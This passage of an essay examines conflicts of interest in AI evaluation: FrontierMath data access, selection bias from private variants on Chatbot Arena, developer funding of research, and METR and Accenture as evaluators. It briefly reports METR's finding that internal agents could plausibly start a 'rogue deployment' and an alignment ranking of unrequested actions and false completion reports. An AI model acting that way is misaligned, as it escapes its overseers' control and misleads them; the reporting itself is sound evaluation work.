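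These gaps are only weak evidence of cheating, because a model that had memorised the solutions should also do well when Epoch runs the test. But they show how far a developer's own figure can differ from an outsider's, even on a benchmark with the same name.

A more direct check is to compare a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems whose solutions Epoch held back. Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch kept 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems entirely to itself, including the questions. This largely answers Romer's objection for that set, although testing an OpenAI model still sends the questions through OpenAI's servers. The results below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

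| Model and problem set | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better in the first column, but on Tier 4 they did worse. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, fits this pattern. It solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, and five of those were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

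On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better where OpenAI had the solutions. Epoch notes that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant, but the test for the easier tiers is not very sensitive. OpenAI had solutions to 237 of those 290 problems, which leaves only 53 for comparison. The standard error of the difference is roughly

*√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 53) ≈ 7.5 percentage points*

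The true advantage could therefore be anywhere from about −5 to +25 points. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty, which could hide an advantage or create a false one. Measuring the same gap for Google's or Anthropic's models would help check this, because neither company had the solutions. If their models also scored higher on the held-back Tier 4 problems, OpenAI's low score on the other Tier 4 problems would be only weak evidence that it had no advantage.

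FrontierMath also had errors unrelated to its funding. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a new version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The old errors might help settle the question of misuse. If a model often gave a wrong answer that appeared only in the old solutions, it had probably been exposed to those solutions.

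### What Epoch changed

Epoch now states beside the scores that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The disclosure also appears on pages that reuse the data, such as Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Readers can see the tie before relying on the scores, which they could not do in November 2024.

Epoch changed more than its disclosure for a newer benchmark of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. A grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, and Epoch alone owns the benchmark. No developer can get the solutions in advance, because nobody has them. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and it has committed to offering that access uniformly and never exclusively. Buyers who solve a problem must tell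 Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it, but they don't have to disclose failed attempts.

The new benchmark still depends partly on developers' money. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI was the only buyer when Epoch launched the full version in July 2026. Epoch also had early access to GPT-5.4 to test it before release. But OpenAI no longer owns the questions or controls who else may use them, and correctly solving an unsolved problem is an achievement regardless of who paid for the program that checks the solution.

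### Blind votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Because voters do not know which company's model wrote which answer, a free trip or a famous brand should not affect their choice. Users have cast more than 10 million votes, according to The Next Web (2026).

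Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that takes account of how strong each opponent was. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a) ÷ 400))*

A lead of 100 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means about 53%. Models near the top are often only a few points apart, so small errors can change the ranking.

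Blind voting protects each vote from bias, but it does not determine which scores the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this using records of about two million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

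Singh and colleagues found that some developers were testing many unreleased versions of a model on Arena under false names. The developers could then publish the score of the version they chose to release and keep the other scores private. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Meta's total was 43 with Arena's separate leaderboard for images included. They found none from universities.

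Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models Meta had been preparing to release, reached second place on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard in early April, but users who tried it were puzzled that it did not seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely reason: Arena's voters had judged a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which Meta had entered but the public could not use.

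### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company enters *N* versions of a model, and all of them are equally good, with a true score of *μ*. Because each version receives a limited number of votes, its measured score also contains some luck:

*measured score = μ + error*

The errors average zero, so any one version's measured score averages *μ*. But the company publishes only the highest score, which is never lower than the first version's and is sometimes higher, so on average the published score is above *μ*.

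In the simplest case, there are two versions, and each error is equally likely to be +10 or −10. The company has to publish a score that is 10 points too low only if both versions are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it can publish one that is 10 points too high. The average error in the published score is therefore

*¾ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = +5 points*

Real errors follow a distribution closer to a bell curve. If their standard deviation is *σ*, the published score is too high by an average of 0.56*σ* for two versions, 1.54*σ* for ten and 2.00*σ* for 27.

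Suppose two developers have equally good models, each with a true score of 1,200. The first enters one version, and the second enters 27 and publishes the best score. If *σ* is 10 points, the first developer's score will average 1,200 and the second's 1,220. The first will score higher only if its one score beats all 27 of the others. Each of the 28 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so that happens one time in 28, and the second developer wins the other 96% of the time.

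| Versions tested in private | Average inflation if *σ* is 10 points | Chance of outranking an equal rival that enters once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 10 | 15 | 91% |
| 27 | 20 | 96% |
| 50 | 22 | 98% |

The last column does not depend on *σ*. More votes make the inflation smaller, but even a tiny inflation is enough to put a model ahead of an equal rival. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody collects new votes after choosing the winner. Drug companies that leave unfavourable trials unpublished create the same kind of bias.

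### How large was the bias on Arena?

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

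LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the 17-point gap between identical copies to ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer that can pick the higher-scoring copy benefits from that noise. The experiment supports this mechanism, although two pairs of models are too few to measure the usual size of the benefit.

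The operators had a stronger objection to the researchers' computer simulation, which gave much larger effects. They pointed out that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores themselves, so the result showed little about Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. The operators estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would inflate the best score by about 11 points, which corresponds to a *σ* of about 5 in the formula above.

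They also argued that the bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive. That is true if the new votes replace the old ones. If Arena averages them together, the bias fades more slowly. After 3,000 lucky votes and 2,000 fresh ones, an initial inflation of 11 points would still be about

*11 × 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 6.6 points*

Finally, the operators said that private testing benefits everyone because it helps developers find their best model. When the versions differ in quality, some of the gain from choosing the best is real and will last however many new votes come in. But the best version on Arena is the one voters like most, and they may reward a friendly tone more than a correct answer. The public benefits only if it gets the version that won, which did not happen with Maverick.

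The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMArena said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues had already noted that Cohere had never tested privately before their experiment and learned of the practice only when it asked. A policy that is formally open to every developer can still mainly benefit the companies that know about it and can afford to build dozens of versions.

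### Who gets the users' questions

Developers also learn from Arena what its users ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) combined. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of the votes, while models from the small company Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

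LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. The figures differ largely because they count different models. Singh and colleagues counted 8.9% for fully open-source models, whose makers release more than the weights, and listed other open-weight models separately. Together the two groups make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it deliberately shows the best models more often because users prefer them, and the biggest companies tend to make those models.

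To find out whether the data help, the researchers trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had learned to please Arena's users more than to be generally useful. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the concern remains because ArenaHard takes its questions from Arena's users and produces rankings that closely match Arena's.

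### What Arena's rules allow now

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules as of 30 April 2026. Several of them address the complaints:

- If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive.
- Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.
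- A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.
- Arena keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

But developers may still test several versions in private, with no published limit except Arena's capacity, and may withdraw one before the test ends. Arena gives the results only to the developer, along with users' conversations to help it improve the model. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Without those rules, a reader can't tell whether a high score came from a company's first attempt or its thirtieth. Fresh votes can remove the effect of luck, but a company that has tested thirty versions has still had more chances to learn what Arena's voters like.

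### Arena's customers and investors

Since September 2025, Arena has also sold detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. When LMArena announced that round in January 2026, it said these companies use its evaluations to improve their models. A rule against selling side services to the companies on the leaderboard would forbid these sales.

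The business's annualised revenue, or what it would earn in a year at its current pace, passed $30 million in December 2025 and reached $100 million by June 2026. The Next Web notes that customers pay for what they use, so this income is less secure than subscriptions. A large developer unhappy with its ranking could buy less.

In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round, which also included a16z and the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Those investors will want revenue to keep growing, and much of it may have to come from the companies that Arena ranks.

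None of this shows that Arena has changed a score to please a customer. Visitors still cast the votes, and Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work. Arena has more freedom to decide which models to show, how to correct for the style of an answer and what to measure next. A commercial tie could affect those choices without anyone intending it.

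Other evaluators have similar ties. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* discusses Scale AI, which ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. The paper tests whether honest evaluators could favour clients who had bought training data from them, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stand-ins for two firms' experts. A new model was trained on each stand-in's answers, and both stand-ins then judged the two new models. Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that model 49% of the time. Human experts may behave differently, but the experiment shows how a firm's preferences can shape both the training data it sells and its evaluations.

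Arena announced that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use, and that it is taking on this role. The announcement is quoted in a Chinese report on the October funding round, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena has also added a ranking for alignment, meaning how well models behave as people intend. The ranking measures, for instance, whether a model takes actions that nobody requested or falsely reports that it has finished a task.

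Several OpenAI models came near the top of the preliminary list, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. OpenAI's models may have behaved better, but the ranking also depends on Arena's decisions about what counts as misbehaviour and how much each kind matters. Buyers who rely on the ranking should know that OpenAI is one of Arena's customers.

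## AI research paid for by AI developers

Researchers need experiments, surveys and economic data, not just benchmarks, to determine whether AI makes programmers faster, helps students learn or puts people out of work. AI developers fund some of this research at universities and do some of it themselves.

### Grants, data and joint posts

In March 2025 OpenAI launched NextGenAI, a consortium with 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. OpenAI promised them $50 million in research grants, money for computing and access to its models, according to *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025). The University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* explains that the university can buy computing power from any provider. This makes the university less dependent on OpenAI than credits for OpenAI's models would.

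Anthropic has greatly increased its grants for economic research. In 2025 it planned 20 to 50 awards of up to $50,000 each, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, or at most $2.5 million in total. In July 2026 it committed $200 million to a new fund, 80 times that maximum. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets a minimum of $1 million per project and a usual range of $5 million to $30 million. The fund would pay for between 7 and 40 projects if all of them fell within that range. A research institute that depends on a $20 million grant has far more to lose by offending the donor than a professor who once received $50,000.

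OpenAI's charitable arm has announced a similar sum, $250 million, for work on AI's economic effects, according to The American Bazaar.

Sometimes a developer's data are worth more to a researcher than its money. In June 2026 OpenAI invited economists to join its Economic Research Exchange. Each project gets $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, which would total $115,000 over a year. It also gets data on how people use OpenAI's products that only OpenAI can supply.

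OpenAI (2026) promises these economists independence in designing and analysing their studies. But they receive the data under a non-disclosure agreement, share interim findings with OpenAI's own economists and must coordinate publication "through the agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says this review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Checking for privacy is reasonable when the data come from users, but "appropriate context" is vaguer. Depending on the final contract, it could let OpenAI request an extra paragraph or give it something close to a right to redact.

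Some academics work for a university and a developer at the same time. OpenAI lists professors at Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School as part-time economists in residence, and doctoral students from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard as visiting researchers. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors between May and July 2026. All three are on leave from their universities.

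The prospect of a job at an AI developer may affect people who have never taken a developer's money. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told Tiku that most people on the floor of his former office at MIT had some idea of working at Anthropic in the future. He has vowed never to work for a big technology company, but he would accept an AI developer's money through a third party.

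### Who takes the money, and who discloses it

Concern about this funding is older than ChatGPT. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared big technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that a company can use funding to look socially responsible, sway a university's decisions, influence scientists' research plans and select academics who are receptive to its views.

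Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had an author with financial ties to a big technology company. They also examined funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, and they are minimums because authors sometimes leave funding out.

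*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is a more thorough study of disclosure. It concerns social media research, but three of the four companies it covers, Google, Microsoft and Meta, also develop AI. The researchers collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, then searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from one of the companies within the three to five years that the journal's disclosure rules cover.

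The researchers found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles disclosed any tie to industry. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one by this measure. The measure is broad because it counts an author who once wrote a paper with a Google employee, even if the new article is about another company's platform. But the search also missed many ties. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

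Most of the 1,210 authors had no detectable tie. A tenth of all the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support, and those who published most often in these journals were the most likely to have ties. Some also judged other people's work. About a third of the articles with an identifiable academic editor had an editor with a recent tie, and none of the published articles mentioned that tie.

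Undisclosed company ties also occur in policy debates. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article that called for AI policy to be based on more evidence. Five of the article's 17 authors had company affiliations that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies that regulation might affect.

### Which questions researchers ask

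A company can influence a field by deciding what to fund, even if it never interferes with a result. Suppose ten teams study whether chatbots help students learn. Five test the students after a week and usually find a benefit, while the other five wait a year and usually find none. If a developer gives the first five enough money to double their output, about two-thirds of new studies will find a benefit instead of about half, even though no team has changed its methods or conclusions.

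Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that articles about why users share misinformation had unusually many industry ties, while articles about how the platforms work had few. This pattern fits this kind of selection, since social media companies would presumably rather have researchers study their users' mistakes than their products' design. But the other three topics, including mental health, showed no such imbalance, and the study doesn't establish whether funding changed researchers' interests or companies funded researchers who already had those interests.

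There is less evidence on how company funding affects the choice of topics in AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers cited a slightly narrower range of fields. The ten fields they cited most received 77% of their citations, compared with 72% for papers without funding. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies influence safety research mainly through work on alignment and on testing models before release. Developers have good reasons to study those subjects, but such work won't reveal much about what happens once millions of people use a model.

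Other researchers also cite company work more often. In the same study, companies' papers on generative AI had an average of 78 citations, and academic ones had 22. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median paper with company funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. Companies may fund better researchers, and they produce software and datasets that other researchers use and cite. Funding type accounts for about 2% of the variation in citations, which is the square of the 0.133 correlation that Gnewuch and Ruas report. They mistakenly give the figure as 13.3%.

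The data that developers share also make some questions easier to study than others. OpenAI asks applicants to its Exchange to show how data on the use of its tools would help answer their question. Pamela Mishkin, who once led OpenAI's economic research and left in May 2026, told Tiku that such data are of limited use for predicting job losses. A worker's chats don't show that her employer is redesigning its whole workflow to do without her. An economist needs access to the employer to study that.

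Both companies' funding covers some subjects that are uncomfortable for them. OpenAI's list of questions includes job displacement and whether AI concentrates markets in a few firms. Anthropic's fund will pay for tests of many ideas from the company's own policy proposals. This could give those ideas an advantage over others, but they include taxes that AI companies might have to pay.

### OpenAI's economics team

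A developer's own economists can use data that outsiders never see, but their employer decides what they may publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. According to people who spoke to the magazine WIRED, he described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises WIRED's report, reports that at least one other member of his team had left. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become wary of publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

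OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024, and that the team studied possible disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But he also wrote that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and that people expected it to take responsibility for AI's outcomes. He may have meant that OpenAI should help solve the problems it reports, but an economist with findings unfavorable to the company could also read the message as a warning.

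Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish more research overall while holding back what it dislikes. The case against OpenAI rests on one departing employee's message and anonymous sources, and eWeek names no study that the company withheld. Other firms face similar complaints. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He declined to name the companies.

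Outsiders can't settle such disputes, because they don't know which studies a company began. AI developers could make that public by registering their economic studies in advance, as drug companies do with many of their trials.

### Two trials of AI for programmers

Productivity research seems to offer a direct test of whether AI developers get more favorable results from research they fund. In 2023 researchers from Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and MIT published a trial of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. Programmers with Copilot finished a task in 56% less time than those without it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, considers GitHub's trials rigorous but advises readers to take the vendor's funding into account.

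METR, a nonprofit that also tests AI developers' models, found the opposite in 2025. Its experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Someone who distrusts industry money might conclude that GitHub's funding produced the better result. But the trials differed in much more than who ran them:

| | Copilot trial, 2023 | METR's trial, 2025 |
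|---|---|---|
| People | 95 freelance programmers | 16 experienced open-source developers |
| Work | The same small web server for everyone, written from scratch | Tasks they chose themselves, in projects they already knew |
| Tools | An early Copilot, which suggested code as they typed | Newer tools such as Cursor Pro, with more capable models |
| Time with AI | 56% less | 19% more |

A programmer starting from scratch can accept any code that works, but a developer who maintains a large project has to make new code fit the existing code. The maintainer may also know the project so well that explaining a task to an AI takes longer than doing it. These differences could account for much of the gap. The difference in tools probably doesn't explain it, since METR's developers had the better ones.

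METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

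METR thinks the true gains from AI were probably larger than it measured. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part because of this. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to keep developers who were enthusiastic about AI. METR calls its new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement.

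Even so, the second trial helps in judging the comparison with Copilot. METR estimated that the original group took 19% more time and that those who returned took 18% less. This difference of 37 percentage points is about half of the 75-point gap between METR's first trial and the Copilot trial. The uncertainty around each estimate is large, but better tools and a different mix of people and tasks may be enough to reverse a result, even when the same organisation runs both trials.

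METR has nothing to sell, but it still has expectations and must choose which results to emphasise. When it surveyed people about how much AI had increased the value of their work, its own staff gave lower answers than any other group (METR, 2026). METR suspects that they were thinking of its earlier findings. When deciding how to present the first trial, its staff considered playing down the slowdown and emphasising how badly developers had judged their own speed, because they thought the second result was more reliable (METR, 2025).

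### What a proper test would need

With only two studies, we cannot separate the effect of the sponsor from everything else:

*gap between the trials = sponsor + people + tasks + tools + chance*

We know the total but not the size of any of its parts, including the sponsor's. Oostrom could estimate the sponsor's part in medicine because she had 509 drug trials to compare. Research on AI coding has far too few comparable studies for such an estimate. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found only 14 studies of programmers' productivity. Nine measured how long tasks took, while the others counted changes to the code or lines written.

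Suppose seven of those studies came from vendors and seven did not, and that results varied between studies with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages would be

*25 × √(1/7 + 1/7) ≈ 13 percentage points*

Researchers would then have a good chance of detecting a sponsorship effect only if it were about 40 points or more. They could easily miss a bias half that size, even though it would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to buy the tool.

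A better test would have several teams run the same experiment, with a neutral body randomly choosing which teams received a developer's money. All the teams would use the same version of the tool, recruit programmers from the same pool and set fixed tasks, so that nobody could leave out the most promising tasks. Every team would register its plan in advance and publish its results. Any consistent difference between the funded and unfunded teams would then be due to the sponsor.

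Researchers could run a cheaper experiment modeled on the study of forensic experts. They would give a hundred economists the same data on AI and employment, telling half that the client was an AI developer and the other half that it was a trade union. This would show whether the client's identity affects the analysis, but it would miss any influence on which data economists get or which papers are published.

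For either test, the researchers would have to decide beforehand which answer favours the company. That is easy for coding tools, because vendors want to show that they make programmers faster, but harder for jobs, because either answer might favour the company. OpenAI's critics accuse it of hiding bad news, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, then an AI adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it.

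## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR is better known for testing whether AI models are dangerous than for its trials with programmers. Developers run most tests of that kind themselves. When they release an important model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, traces every evaluation in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so.

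The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some take money from the developers whose models they help test. Much of the funding for outside evaluation comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments.

These counts are only a rough guide to who checks what. A quick benchmark run counts as much as a month-long investigation, and any evaluator or funder that nobody disclosed is missing. But if there are few funders, an evaluator that wants to avoid developers' money has few other sources of funding. And if those funders agree about which dangers matter, most independent tests may cover the same ones.

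### METR's donors and free tokens

METR is funded mainly by donations. The supporters it lists include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute and several pooled funds, which combine many donors' money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office.

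METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. Those employees may own shares in their company, so a gift from one of them could create much the same conflict of interest as a gift from the company. METR also promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

METR does accept free tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. It calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Even a small gift changed people's choices in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment. With $71 million in commitments, METR could presumably buy a lot of tokens itself. But only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model, the company's training records or its engineers for interviews, so METR has access dependence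 even though it doesn't take any money from developers.

Outside evaluators have always had to accept conditions to get access. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people to regard its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits. All of that work was done under non-disclosure agreements, and METR still accepts such terms for some tests. When it published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) warned readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

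### Accenture, an evaluator that is also a customer

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator to work inside the company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing safeguards and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) puts the total at $2 billion. Anthropic's half is about 14 times what METR raised from all its donors in six months, but the money is for building evaluation capacity in general, not just Accenture's fee.

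Accenture also does a lot of other business with Anthropic. It is one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other company uses Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, on a larger scale. The two firms are developing products together for highly regulated industries, according to Anthropic's account of their commercial partnership.

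As a customer, Accenture has some reason to be strict, since it suffers if the product fails. But it also earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude, so a damning evaluation could hurt its sales.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to carry on without Anthropic's business, although the people at Faculty who do the evaluating would lose a big project. METR easily meets the financial part of the standard, but it can't work inside Anthropic without Anthropic's permission, which is surely a form of operational dependence.

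Anthropic conceded that paying its own evaluator was not ideal. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer a pooled fund or government to pay, and is paying directly because neither source of funding exists yet. A pooled fund could act as a payment firewall, but Accenture's other business with Anthropic would still give it a stake in Claude's success, even if a government paid for every test.

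### The claims METR left out

Earlier in 2026, METR had negotiated better terms for a larger project. Between 16 February and 16 March it examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how the company used and monitored them.

METR published the results in May as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have protected it well against the companies' countermeasures.

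The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but they kept other kinds of control. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without the public hearing of it. Companies could also redact or anonymise their private information, and METR disclosed redactions only when its staff thought them highly relevant to the conclusions. METR removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

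Letting developers withdraw silently could bias what the public learns. Suppose six developers join such a project and two withdraw when the early results look bad. Readers would see findings about only the other four and might think the industry is safer than it is. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's project, but under those terms readers would not have known if it had.

METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and its staff were slower to object to redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

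METR qualified this admission by saying that the unflattering claims it left out were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question, and that it stands by its conclusions. A careful evaluator might drop weak and irrelevant claims about anyone. But METR listed these omissions among the effects of its relationships with the companies, which suggests that it might have kept some of the claims if it had not needed the companies' goodwill. Whether a claim is "solidly defensible" is also a matter of judgment, and even an honest person can interpret evidence in a self-serving way.

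The missing comparisons between developers may have mattered more than the missing claims. Regulators and customers would like to know which developer monitors its agents best, and a developer that ranked last would have a strong reason to improve.

METR has nevertheless criticised the companies publicly and quite harshly. Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said that a survey Anthropic relied on was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access than before, so the bad review did not end the relationship, at least that time.

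### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, progress could become too fast for people to control. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

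METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and said it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Much of the public evidence came from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. An evaluator who wanted to please a company could choose a convenient figure from such a wide range. METR published the alternatives, which let readers see how much the estimate depended on its choice of method.

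Readers could not check the rest of the evidence as easily. Anthropic had the right to redact any private information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

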